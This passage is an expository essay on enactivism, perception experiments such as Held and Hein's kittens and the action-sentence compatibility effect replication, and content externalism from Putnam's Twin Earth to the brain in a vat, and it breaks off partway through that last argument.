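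### *The Embodied Mind*

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch combined biology, phenomenology and Buddhist philosophy. They introduced the word "enaction" and held that a creature's mind and its world arise together from the history of what the creature has done, and that neither is ready-made.

Enactivists take the living cell as their model. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, a living system is *operationally closed*, meaning that each process in it enables others and depends on others in turn, as the reactions of a metabolism do. A closed system can still depend on its surroundings. Some insects and spiders breathe under water from air bubbles trapped in the hairs of their abdomens, and enactivists count such a bubble as part of what keeps the animal's network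 of processes going. The network is also *precarious*, since it runs down unless it keeps remaking itself. A system that has to keep itself going finds some things good for it and others bad, which enactivists call *sense-making*. Bacteria, for example, swim towards sugar, which matters to them because of their metabolism.

The argument for "bringing forth a world" runs over several books. In outline it goes like this.

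1. A living thing has to keep producing and maintaining itself.
2. Conditions around it can therefore be better or worse for it.
3. Which ones are better or worse depends on its own organisation and activity as well as on its surroundings.
4. To perceive is to guide one's own actions with respect to such conditions.
5. So a creature perceives features that its own body and activity help to make what they are.
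6. A creature's world is the whole domain of these features.
7. So a creature brings forth its world and does not find it ready-made.

The first four steps are plausible, but the fifth is a problem. Sugar is food for a bacterium because of the bacterium's metabolism, but it would still be sugar without it. Facts that depend on a creature's constitution can also be known from outside that creature's perspective. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that people eat safely, and a vet knows this without sharing a dog's metabolism. To reach the strong form of the conclusion, enactivists also need to claim that perceived features have no basis that could be specified without mentioning the perceiver. Their main example is colour.

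### Colour

Suppose light came in only three bands. An animal has one receptor that adds up the energy in bands 1 and 2, and another that registers band 3. Lights with energies (4, 0, 2) and (1, 3, 2) both give it the readings 4 and 2, so they look the same to this animal. A second animal has an extra receptor for band 1 alone. That receptor reads 4 for the first light and 1 for the second, so this animal can tell them apart.

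Real eyes work on the same principle, with receptors whose ranges overlap. Most people have three types of cone and dogs have two. Honeybees also have three types of receptor, but one responds best to ultraviolet, and many birds have four types of cone. Two paints that look the same to people may therefore look different to a pigeon, so whether they are the same colour depends on who is looking. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, says that different species have incommensurable colour worlds. He concludes that colours consist in relations between perceivers and their environments, so that an animal's capacities help to constitute colour.

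A realist can reply that each animal merely detects a different feature of the same light. In the toy case, the first animal detects the sum of bands 1 and 2, which is an objective quantity. The enactivist can fairly answer that nothing in the light itself groups (4, 0, 2) with (1, 3, 2). They belong together because a certain kind of eye adds those bands, and if no such eye had evolved, nobody would have had a reason to put them in one class. So the body determines which lights are grouped together, but not how much energy each band contains.

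This supports the perspective claim about colours as animals see them, but gives little support to the limit claim. A physicist with neither kind of eye could learn everything in the example, and people did discover that bees see ultraviolet.

Thompson wants to extend this claim to shape, which philosophers have usually counted among the features that things have regardless of perceivers. He says that what counts as a shape or a boundary for a perceiver depends on how it divides up its environment as it moves and senses. This is plausible as an account of which things an animal picks out as single objects, but less plausible as an account of their shapes, because a square peg that is too wide for a round hole will jam whichever animal pushes it.

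### Gibson, Noë and Thompson

Three accounts of active perception differ over how much the perceiver contributes. The American psychologist James Gibson gave the most realist one. He held that the light reaching any point already has structure, and that some features of this structure, which he called *invariants*, stay the same as an animal moves. On level ground, for instance, the horizon cuts two telegraph poles of equal height at the same fraction of their length, however far away they are. By moving, the animal discovers these invariants but does not create them, and it could discover them just as well if someone carried it.

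The American philosopher Alva Noë, who developed the *sensorimotor* theory with Kevin O'Regan, thinks that perceivers do contribute to invariants, because these belong to the whole loop of moving and sensing. A line is straight for a perceiver if sensory stimulation stays the same as the eyes move along it, whereas the stimulation changes along a curved line. The theory predicts that people who move themselves may perceive something different from people who are moved by someone else in exactly the same way, and Thompson cites experiments on depth perception in its support. Even so, Noë resisted the phrase "bringing forth a world" for years. "We make experience, not the world," he wrote in 2021, but he conceded in the same passage that acting in the world alters it and, in that sense, makes it.

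Thompson thinks Noë should take his own view further. If what counts as an object for a perceiver is a stable pattern of interaction that includes the perceiver, then no one can remove the experience without changing the world. He uses "world" to mean the setting in which things show up as meaningful to someone. A world has a foreground and a background, which the universe as physicists describe it lacks. Unlike Heidegger, who called animals "world poor", Thompson thinks they have worlds too.

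He gives the slogan two readings. On the *ontic* reading, creatures and their surroundings change each other, as when animals build nests and dams or plants create shade. Biologists call this *niche construction*. On the *ontological* reading, without enaction there is no world in the sense of things being present to anyone.

The ontic reading is true, but Gibson could have accepted it, since a dam, once built, obstructs the river independently of anyone's mind, just as a cliff does. The ontological reading is true almost by definition, because if "world" means what is present to someone, there is no world without that someone. The substantial disagreement is about objects, and Gibson better explains at least one of Thompson's cases. Stimulation stays constant as the eye moves along a ruler because the ruler's edge is straight.

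### A brain inside its own model

Enactivists have always objected to the picture of a mind inside that represents a world outside. The most popular current form of this picture is *predictive processing*, which the philosopher Andy Clark sets out in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016). On this account, the brain receives only energy at the body's sensory surfaces, so it builds layered models of what is probably causing that energy and uses them to predict the next signals. When a prediction fails, the brain adjusts its models or moves the body to get better signals. The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls the resulting perception a "controlled hallucination".

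Thompson thinks that this view undermines itself. If we directly experience only the content of our brain's model, then the brains we study in laboratories and scanners are also part of that model, because we know about them only through experience. We then have no grounds for speaking of a physical brain outside the model that does the modelling. He told Nautilus that the view also makes nonsense of science as a shared enterprise, because each scientist would be shut in a private universe.

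In *Can Contemporary Cognitive Science Coherently Accommodate Itself?*, Baz quotes Clark's statement that when all goes well we perceive "the structured external world itself". This is not the view that Thompson describes. On Clark's account, we use a model to perceive the world, as meteorologists use one to learn about tomorrow's storm. Thompson's argument works against anyone who takes "hallucination" literally, but to use it against Clark he would have to assume that whoever knows something by means of a model knows only the model. David Stove found the same mistake in the short argument from Kant.

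Baz objects more carefully that Clark takes for granted that we are at bottom matter with energies washing over it. Clark also says that we perceive the world as divided up by our organism's needs and possible actions. By Clark's own theory, then, this physical description should be one more hypothesis that some brains have found useful, and the brains of people who believe in immaterial souls seem to do no worse. Clark might answer, Baz allows, that the sciences abstract from our particular needs and so come closer to things as they are. But Baz thinks cognitive scientists should at least admit that they cannot justify their physicalism from inside their own theory.

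They probably should, but this is a smaller fault than incoherence. Researchers use their eyes to study eyesight, which requires only that their theory of vision not imply that they couldn't have discovered it. Clark's theory meets this requirement. Enactivists have to meet it too, since their case rests on cells, metabolisms and diving insects, which they also know only as human beings with human bodies.

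### The body's two roles

Jeuk turns this into an objection to enactivism. Followers of Merleau-Ponty say that the body is a condition of there being objects for us. But the enactivists' favourite example is a bacterium among sugar molecules, where the body is one object among others and the biologist describes both the body and the sugar in advance. Jeuk argues that a condition of there being objects cannot itself be one of those objects. He quotes Merleau-Ponty's remark that "the thing is in place, but perception is nowhere", and concludes that debates about whether the mind is in the head or spreads into the world are confused. Unless enactivists clear this up, others can restate their view as the unexciting claim that organisms represent only those features of a given world that matter to them.

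Jeuk accepts that the body has the first role, but wants enactivists to keep it apart from the second. He also mentions a difficulty for his own position. When I touch one hand with the other, the hand that feels is also felt, and Edmund Husserl and Merleau-Ponty both took this to show that the living body has a place among the things it touches. Jeuk replies that the body could have such a place only in space as we experience it, not in the space of physics.

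Thompson gives his fullest answer in *The Blind Spot* (Frank, Gleiser and Thompson, 2024), written with two physicists. They accept both roles and say that the two cannot be separated. Everything we investigate, brains included, appears within experience, and experience depends on a living body. They call this a "strange loop" and, in a passage quoted in Closer To Truth's *Frank/Gleiser/Thompson’s “The Blind Spot”*, say that "the primacy of consciousness and the primacy of embodiment enfold each other". They also deny that reality is made of consciousness, because that does not follow from our knowing it consciously. A sympathetic reviewer in Footnotes2Plato's *Discussing The Blind Spot with Gregg Henriques* (2024) says they point out the tension without fully resolving it.

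The tension goes away if "condition" means different things in the two roles. My body is a condition of objects being present to me, and it is also an object that existed before I knew anything about it. This is no more contradictory than a camera photographing itself in a mirror. Lorenz, who compared our *a priori* forms to a Leica, could have said the same. But this solution weakens the enactivist position, because the body then conditions only our access to objects, not their existence.

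### Events before life

Quentin Meillassoux raised a related problem in *After Finitude* (2006). He criticizes the whole tradition since Kant that holds we can know things only in relation to a knower. Brassier's *The Enigma of Realism* explains that Meillassoux uses the term *arche-fossil* for a material that bears traces of events from before life existed, such as a radioactive isotope in a rock or the light of an old star. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so a mineral grain that began with no lead and now holds one atom of lead-206 from decay for each remaining atom of uranium-238 is about 4.5 billion years old. Some meteorites are that old, and no living thing existed when they formed.

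This date poses a problem for enactivists. If the meteorite formed before any organism enacted anything, its existence did not depend on enaction. If instead the date is true only "for us", the enactivist has changed what geologists mean by it, since they are talking about what happened then and not about how present-day investigators organise their experience. Herbrechter (2022), in *Introduction*, quotes Meillassoux, who wants philosophy to recover the ability "to know what is whether we are or not". The problem is sharper for enactivists than it was for Kant, because living bodies began at a time geologists can estimate, while Kant's forms of intuition have no date of origin.

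A reply could draw on *The Blind Spot*. Its main charge is that people quietly replace the world they perceive with a mathematical model of it, which Husserl called *surreptitious substitution*. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson (2024), in *Book Excerpt*, give the example of the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that take up no space, though no such molecules exist. Their earlier essay, *The blind spot*, applies the idea to time, arguing that physicists can only reconstruct the history of the universe from inside it, and that the time in their equations gets its meaning from time as people live through it. Keiling (2023), in *Being before Time?*, examines a similar defence in Heidegger and argues that the appeal to events before there were knowers takes a particular understanding of time for granted.

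The reply is sound as a point about meaning, since nobody who had never waited for anything could understand "4.5 billion years". But it doesn't change the date. The word "meteorite" also depends on speakers, and meteorites fell before anyone spoke. Thompson seems to accept this when he says that the cosmos contains our world, while the intelligibility of the cosmos lies within our world. On that reading, enactivists can agree with geologists about every date, and Meillassoux's objection applies only to people who take "bringing forth a world" to mean making whatever exists.

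Frank and colleagues still draw a stronger conclusion in the essay. They say that scientists can test which models work better, but that "these tests never give us nature as it is in itself", since experience is present at every step. That shows there is no science without experiencers. It does not show that scientific findings are partly about experiencers, and a finding about the age of a meteorite plainly is not. The book makes a better case for the limit claim with an example from cosmology, that we cannot observe anything outside the region from which light has had time to reach us. That is a real limit on embedded knowers, but it comes from the speed of light and the age of the universe, and it would apply to a creature with any kind of body.

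## Experiments on action, body and environment in perception and understanding

Enactivists predict that people who move themselves will sometimes perceive things differently from people who are carried. Psychologists have tested predictions like this since the 1950s, usually by separating two things that normally go together, such as seeing a room and walking through it.

The results bear mostly on the interaction claim and the constitution claim. Opponents of the constitution claim can accept what the philosopher Susan Hurley called the "Input-Output Picture", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* describes. On this picture, turning my head affects what I see only by changing the light that reaches my eyes.

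Experiments cannot easily confirm the constitution claim. A cake fails without flour, which is part of it, and also without an oven, which is not. Likewise, if perception fails when experimenters prevent movement, movement could be part of perception or only a cause of it. The opposite result is more informative, because if perception continues without movement, movement cannot be an essential part of it.

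### Kittens, prisms and wheelchairs

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and then put them, one pair at a time, in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked round in a harness, pulling the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a *visual cliff*, a glass sheet with a shallow step under one side and a steep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that animals have to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight.

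*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which each kitten acted as its own control, using one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Later it could cope with the visual cliff using the first eye but not the second, so the passengers in the original experiment had not failed simply because they were timid or unused to walking.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result, and in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues proposed that the passengers had just paid less attention. In their experiment, kittens that could not walk around passed the cliff test if they had been given something worth watching, either toy cars racing on a track or a go-cart that the kittens could start by lifting their heads. Kittens that had spent as long in the light with little to attend to failed the test.

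Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that Walk's kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and may have learned from those movements. They also mention the philosopher Jesse Prinz's objection that the carousel experiment measured behaviour, not sight. Both kittens may have seen the drop equally well, but the passenger may not yet have learned how to move its legs in response.

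Held's team also tested human adults. In one experiment, people watched their own hand through a prism that shifted everything sideways. Some moved the hand, some had an experimenter move it for them, and some kept it still. They then marked where the corners of a square appeared to be, and only those who had moved their own hand had learned to correct for the shift. In another experiment, people who walked about wearing prisms adapted to them, but people pushed in a wheelchair did not. People who drove the wheelchair themselves did not adapt either, which suggested to Held's team that people must make the particular movements whose link with sight has changed.

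Several other researchers found just as much adaptation in passive conditions, and some found adaptation with no movement at all. A likely reason is that someone looking through a prism sees the hand in one place and feels it in another. That mismatch is the same whoever moves the hand, and a person can learn from noticing it. By the 1970s most researchers in the field had concluded that moving oneself helps adaptation but is not essential.

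Bermejo and colleagues think this consensus was reached too quickly. They distinguish factors that only affect how well something happens, factors it requires, and factors that are part of what it is. They place a learner's own activity in the last group, partly because someone who is not trying to do anything has no standard for noticing a mistake. But they also count shifts of attention as activity, and even include a paralysed patient learning to use a brain–computer interface. They are therefore claiming that nobody learns to perceive without doing something, even if only attending. This may well be true, but it is much weaker than Held's claim, and the results from Walk's kittens fit it as well as those from Held's do.

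### Seeing depth while moving

Movement should matter most when sensory information is ambiguous. A bump passing leftwards under a still finger pushes it sideways in the same way as a hole passing rightwards, so the person cannot tell the two apart. If the person moves the finger, the direction of movement shows which it is. In their 2005 review, *Depth perception by the active observer*, Wexler and van Boxtel report that people can tell virtual bumps from virtual holes when they explore with their own hand, but can only guess when the surface moves under a still finger.

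This problem, like that of the thermometer in warm water, amounts to one equation with two unknowns, but here the knower's own action supplies the missing value.

Vision has a similar ambiguity. When I move my head, the images of near things cross my retina faster than those of far things, and I can judge depth from this pattern of movement, known as *optic flow*. In *Self-motion and the perception of stationary objects* (2001), Mark Wexler and colleagues showed that moving and still observers perceive different three-dimensional structures from the same visual stimulus. Researchers had previously assumed that it made no difference whether the observer or the object moved, as long as the flow was the same.

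One experiment uses a display that is consistent with two different tilted planes, which rotate about different axes. Only one of the planes also changes its distance from the observer. Observers who keep still nearly always see the plane that only rotates. Observers who move their heads towards the display, and receive the same optic flow, report a mixture of the two. The visual system seems to favour whichever interpretation keeps things still relative to the ground, and a stationary plane would get nearer as the observer approached. When someone else moves the observer's head, the results fall between those for observers who keep still and those for observers who move their own heads.

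Commands to the muscles therefore seem to contribute something beyond the feeling of motion. Wexler's *Voluntary Head Movement and Allocentric Perception of Space* reports three further experiments, which compared voluntary head movements with similar involuntary ones. People were more likely to judge things relative to the ground, rather than to themselves, when they moved voluntarily. This difference shrank or disappeared when the command did not match the movement.

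This matters for the perspective claim because here acting makes perception less tied to the perceiver's own position. Wexler and van Boxtel describe a similar result in infants of about seven and a half months, who watched someone hide an object, say to their left, and were then moved to the opposite side of the table. Infants who could not yet crawl, or who crawled on their bellies, kept searching on their left, while those who crawled on hands and knees tended to search correctly on their right.

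There is counter-evidence about how steeply a surface seems to slope. For a flat surface seen by someone moving sideways, the rate at which the image deforms, *d*, is approximately

*d* = *s* × *r*,

where *s* is the tangent of the surface's slant and *r* is how fast the surface and the observer rotate relative to each other. A surface slanted at 45° with *r* = 0.32 radians per second produces the same *d* as one slanted at 63° with *r* = 0.16. Observers who know how fast their heads are moving, and assume that the surface is still, could work out *r* and then solve for *s*. The surface would look equally steep whether they moved fast or slowly.

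In *Bayesian Modeling of Perceived Surface Slant from Actively-Generated and Passively-Observed Optic Flow*, Caudek, Fantoni and Domini (2011) had people move their heads either at about normal walking speed or 80 per cent slower. Slower movement reduced the slant people reported by 60 per cent for virtual surfaces and 75 per cent for real ones. Reported slant also fell by 51 per cent for people who sat still and watched a replay of the same optic flow.

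Caudek and colleagues can explain most of this with a rule that uses only the image, in which perceived slant grows with the square root of *d*. The two head speeds corresponded to rotations of about 0.32 and 0.07 radians per second, so the rule predicts that perceived slant will be about 53 per cent lower at the slower speed. The fall was larger for real surfaces, but including head speed in the statistical model improved its fit only slightly.

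They accept that the direction in which a surface appears to tilt depends on self-motion. An earlier study, *Perception of plane orientation from self-generated and passively observed optic flow*, found that moving observers judged tilt more precisely and that their judgements of slant followed the true slant more closely. The two groups therefore disagree about slant but agree about tilt, where there is good evidence that people use their own movements.

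### Seeing through the skin

In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a device that used a grid of 400 small stimulators to turn the picture from a television camera into vibrations on blind people's backs. With training, people who controlled the camera themselves could recognise objects and came to perceive them as in front of them rather than on their skin. In later experiments with similar devices, people regularly did better when the vibrations depended on their own movements than when they felt recorded vibrations.

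Froese and Ortiz-Garin see a flaw in this comparison. With a recording, users lose control of the vibrations, which also stop matching their movements, so either change could explain the poor performance. A 2017 experiment on mice has the same problem. One mouse's running controlled the scene on two screens, while a second mouse saw the same scene however it moved.

To separate the effect of controlling a movement from that of the regular link between movement and sensation, Froese and Ortiz-Garin attached two hand-held devices to a single sliding bar. Each device vibrated with a strength that depended on its distance from nearby objects. In each of 35 pairs, one blindfolded participant slid the bar while the other rested a hand on the second device and was moved along with it, so both felt nearly the same movements and vibrations. They had to say which of two objects, 5 cm and 8 cm wide,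 was wider. Across 60 trials, the active participants were right 70.8 per cent of the time and the passive ones 72.1 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant (*t*(34) = −0.75, *p* = 0.46).

The 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from an advantage of about five percentage points for the passive participants to about two points for the active ones. A large benefit from being in control is therefore unlikely, at least in this task. But several participants said afterwards that they had worked out the widths by counting how long each vibration lasted, which passive participants can do just as well. Enactivists can also reply that people who have already acquired a perceptual skill may need only the potential to move. That reply makes the theory much harder to test unless enactivists say how to detect the potential.

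### Understanding sentences with the arms

Some psychologists extend the constitution claim from perception to language. On the *simulation* view, people understand "Art handed you the pen" partly by rehearsing the movement in their motor system. The best-known evidence is a 2002 study in which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked 35 people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when their hand moved in the same direction as the action in the sentence. This *action–sentence compatibility effect* was 155 milliseconds, against an average response time of 1,766 milliseconds.

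Others reported similar effects, but Megan Papesh found none in eight of her nine experiments. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, then tested for the effect in 18 laboratories. Glenberg was also a co-author. Before collecting the data, the group agreed that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to be interesting, and that one over 100 milliseconds would match the earlier literature.

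Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If it made sense, they released the key and pressed another one, nearer to them or further away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The main measure was the time from the start of the sentence until they released the key. Of the 1,492 people recruited, 1,278 remained after exclusions. These are the average times for the 903 native English speakers, in milliseconds.

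| | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about action towards the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence about action away from the listener | 1,941 | 1,942 |

If the effect were real, the numbers in the top left and bottom right cells would be smaller than the other two, but each pair adds up to 3,870. The statistical analysis put the effect between about −0.6 and +0.4 per cent of response time, compared with almost 9 per cent in the 2002 study. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. That includes the six that tested fluent non-native speakers, although those six had to discard many sentences because of errors.

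Morey and colleagues draw a cautious conclusion because they tested one version of the task, adapted from a 2006 experiment, and other evidence for motor involvement in language comes from different tasks and from brain imaging. But *On the nature of action-sentence compatibility effects* (2024) reports a further series of experiments without robust effects, and argues that some of the earlier successes can be explained without simulation.

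Brain imaging shows that motor areas become active when people read or hear about actions, but Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza have argued that this activity may result from understanding rather than produce it. In the same way, Pavlov's dogs salivated because they had recognised the bell.

### Arrowheads and rectangles

The environment could shape perception over a lifetime as well as from moment to moment. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with fins that spread outwards from its ends looks longer than an equal line with arrowheads. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits compared people in many societies and found large differences in the strength of the illusion, results that Joseph Henrich and colleagues publicised again in 2010. American undergraduates needed the line with arrowheads to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San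 foragers in the Kalahari were hardly affected. A popular explanation is that people who grow up among square-cornered buildings learn to read the outward fins as the far corner of a room, and so see the line as more distant and longer.

Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued against this cultural explanation in 2025, in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* They note that some animals, including fish, are subject to the illusion, that it survives when curves or dots replace the straight fins, and that blind people experience it by touch. Children in India who had been blind from birth saw it almost as soon as surgeons removed their cataracts. This is the hardest result for the cultural explanation, because the children had hardly any time to learn what corners look like. Amir and Firestone also find the old field studies inconsistent.

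Ivan Kroupin and colleagues, also in 2025, reported wide cultural differences in how people see other figures. One of them, the Coffer illusion, is a grid of striped panels that also contains circles. Participants in Britain and the United States mostly saw rectangles, whereas Himba villagers in rural Namibia mostly saw circles. The two papers are compatible, because the Müller-Lyer illusion could be largely innate while people's surroundings affect how they group lines into shapes.

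Kroupin's result gives some support to the perspective claim, since upbringing seems to affect what people notice first. It gives less support to the limit claim, because the circles and the rectangles are both on the page, and someone who sees one can usually learn to find the other.

### Colour without sight

Studies of people blind from birth can directly test whether knowing what things look like requires having seen them. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny published a study in which 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults sorted and ordered animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour.

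Blind participants seem to have worked out much of an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was, for example by giving bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. If they had instead been remembering what others told them, such as that elephants are grey, they should have done best on the features that sighted people find easiest to put into words. But the two groups disagreed most on colour, which was the easiest to describe.

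In a 2021 study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted people know about colour. Blind participants agreed less with sighted ones about the colours of particular things. But they understood how colour works, and expected two examples of a natural kind, such as two lemons, to share a colour more reliably than two cars. They made similar inferences about imaginary objects that nobody had described to them.

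These results count against any version of the constitution claim according to which understanding "yellow" requires re-creating the experience of seeing it. They are compatible with the interaction claim, because blind people learn about colour through contact with sighted people. They also don't show that blind participants know what yellow looks like, if that means knowing what it is like to see it.

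Language models are a more extreme case because they learn about the world largely from text. Qihui Xu and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models. The models' ratings were close to people's on features such as emotional tone, less close on sensory features, and least close on motor features, such as how strongly a word's meaning involves the hands or feet. Models trained on images as well as text did better on visual features. These models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The test also partly assumes the rater has a body, since someone who has never kicked a ball might misjudge how strongly people associate a word with their feet and still understand the word.

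### Calibration and simulation

Action calibrates perception, and the best evidence comes from experiments that change the relation between two sources of information and measure what people learn. Wexler and van Boxtel describe one in which people saw a surface whose depth cues disagreed slightly, while a device let them feel it with their hands. What they felt agreed with only one of the cues, and they later gave that cue more weight when judging surfaces by eye alone. Bermejo and colleagues describe another in which people walked on a treadmill towed by a tractor, so that the ground passed at the wrong speed for their steps. Neither the walking nor the passing scenery alone could explain how they recalibrated.

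These findings strengthen the interaction claim because they show that people use the results of their own actions to correct their senses. The findings do not settle whether the causal reading or the constitutive one is right, since a thermometer also needs calibrating and the standard used to calibrate it never becomes part of it.

The evidence that understanding needs bodily simulation is much weaker. The behavioural effect that seemed to support this claim disappeared in the largest test, and people born blind understand a good deal about colours they cannot picture. Motor activity may still help with some kinds of comprehension, and the imaging results are a reason to keep investigating. Even for calibration, Wexler and van Boxtel left open whether the relevant signals are the commands a person sends to the hand or the forces the hand feels in return.

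## How the environment fixes what a thought is about

Content externalists claim that two people could match in body, brain and sensation and still think about different things because their surroundings differ. On their view, perception experiments that compare people who move themselves with people whom someone else moves could not detect this difference. Externalists argue mainly from imaginary cases, so much of the dispute is over how to describe those cases.

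### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a compound with a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the planet's English speakers call it "water". Putnam sets the date to 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact double on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and inner monologue.

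1. Oscar and his double are in the same internal state.
2. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, and his double's refers to XYZ.
3. If internal state alone fixed what a word refers to, people in the same state would refer to the same thing.
4. So internal state alone does not fix what a word refers to.

Putnam's conclusion about meaning also depends on the traditional assumption that a word's meaning determines what it refers to. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge then extended the argument from words to thoughts. If Oscar's word refers to water, then the belief he expresses by saying "water is wet" is about water, and his double's belief is about something else.

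An obvious objection is that in 1750 "water" meant any clear, drinkable liquid found in lakes, and so covered both. Putnam replies that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that other stuff counts as water if it is the same liquid as this, which may take a lot of science to find out. An English speaker in 1750 would have called XYZ "water", but would have been mistaken, like someone who calls fool's gold "gold". Putnam's reply depends on the things people called "water" having a common nature. If half of Earth's lakes had held XYZ all along, the word would have covered both liquids.

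A well-known flaw in the example is that human bodies are mostly water, so the double could not be an exact copy. Putnam has other examples that avoid this problem. In one, he says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and has the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" refers to elms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes a real case, in which British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round. A Briton and an American who know nothing about salad leaves could both think "chicory is delicious" and have different leaves in mind.

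### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam's main example changes the liquid. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, changes only how other people talk.

Burge begins with a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, but who also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts the correction and asks what might be wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same physical history, the same pains and the same words running through his head, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. Burge argues that in this second situation the man has no beliefs about arthritis at all. Nobody around him has a word that means arthritis, so it is hard to see how he could have picked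 up the idea. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he believes something different, and it may be true.

The argument depends on the premise that someone can have beliefs about arthritis while misunderstanding what arthritis is. The philosopher Gabriel Segal rejects this. He says arthritis just is an inflammation of the joints, so a person who doesn't know this lacks the concept. In his view, the man has a concept of his own, which he wrongly associates with the word "arthritis".

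Segal's account has trouble explaining how the man responds to the doctor. If he had been using a private concept that covers thighs, his belief would have been true, and he ought to tell the doctor that they are talking about different things. Instead he gives up the belief, as people usually do when an expert corrects them. Segal could say that the man is only giving up a belief about how to use a word. That would be a reasonable description of someone who misuses "arthritis" in every sentence, but this man is right about most things to do with the disease.

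Putnam summed up his view with the slogan that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". A reviewer of *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this is misleading and that Burge's view is better. On Burge's view, meanings are in the head, but which meanings they are depends partly on what is outside it. Donald Davidson made a similar point about sunburn, which is a condition of the skin but counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Content externalism therefore differs from active externalism, on which some of the thinking takes place outside the body.

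### Narrow content

Oscar and his double both reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and it seems odd to explain the same movement by two different beliefs. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the causes of behaviour must be internal. Lifting 100 kilograms on the Moon does not show that an astronaut is stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth, since a fair test would put both in the same place.

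Saul Kripke's example of Pierre gives another reason to look for something internal. Pierre grows up in France believing that "Londres" is pretty, then moves to an ugly part of London and decides that "London" is not, without realising that both names refer to the same city. If we describe his beliefs only by the city they are about, he contradicts himself, but he has not reasoned badly.

For reasons like these, many philosophers accept what Putnam and Burge say about ordinary content, which is *wide* because it varies with the thinker's surroundings, but add a second kind called *narrow content*. Narrow content depends only on the thinker's intrinsic properties, so exact duplicates always share it. Externalists such as Burge reply that psychologists may properly classify internal causes by their relations to the outside. Biologists, for example, would count a heart and an organ for pumping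 waste as different organs even if the two were similar enough to swap.

Narrow content has proved difficult to define. One proposal is that Oscar and his double share a description, such as "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here". But the meanings of "liquid" and "lake" may depend on a thinker's surroundings as much as the meaning of "water" does. Another proposal treats narrow content as a rule that assigns a wide content to each environment a thinker might be in. If Oscar and his double each look at a beaker and think "that beaker contains water", the truth of each thought depends on both the beaker and the thinker's past.

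| Liquid in the beaker | Thinker learned "water" among H₂O | Thinker learned "water" among XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | true | false |
| XYZ | false | true |
| Sulphuric acid | false | false |

Each column of verdicts is a wide content. The two men share the rule that assigns people one column or the other depending on their past. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes, this rule is not true or false of anything until someone specifies the environment, so it is doubtful whether it should be called "content".

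The philosopher David Chalmers has a version that avoids this problem. He considers all the ways the world might be that can't be ruled out without experience, and defines a belief's narrow content by which of them would make it true. If the lakes turned out to hold XYZ, Oscar would conclude that water was XYZ, not that there was no water in them. So his belief that the lakes contain water would be true whether they turned out to hold H2O or XYZ, and so would his double's.

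Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argued in 2018 that no narrow content can do useful work. In one of their cases, two exact duplicates sit in identical offices, one in room 250 and the other in room 251, and each thinks "I am in room 250". They share their narrow content, but only one is right, so narrow contents must be true or false relative to a thinker as well as a world. Another case requires adding a time, and they argue that the additions do not stop at a reasonable point. Chalmers already allows for a thinker and a time, so only the more elaborate cases trouble him. If his account survives those, so does part of Descartes's picture of the thinker as private.

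### The brain in the vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam uses externalism to argue against scepticism. He begins with an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has no connection with him. Putnam thinks that, likewise, nothing intrinsic to a word or mental image makes it refer to one thing rather than another.

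Putnam then supposes that a brain has always been in a vat of nutrients, connected to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. The machinery arose by chance, so no programmer who knew about vats could have given the brain's words their meaning. His argument has six steps.

1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if its user has a suitable causal connection with things of that kind, directly or through other speakers.
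2. The brain's use of "vat" has no suitable connection with real vats.
3. So the brain's word "vat" does not refer to vats. At most it refers to whatever in the computer regularly produces the experience of seeing a vat, which we can call a vat-image.
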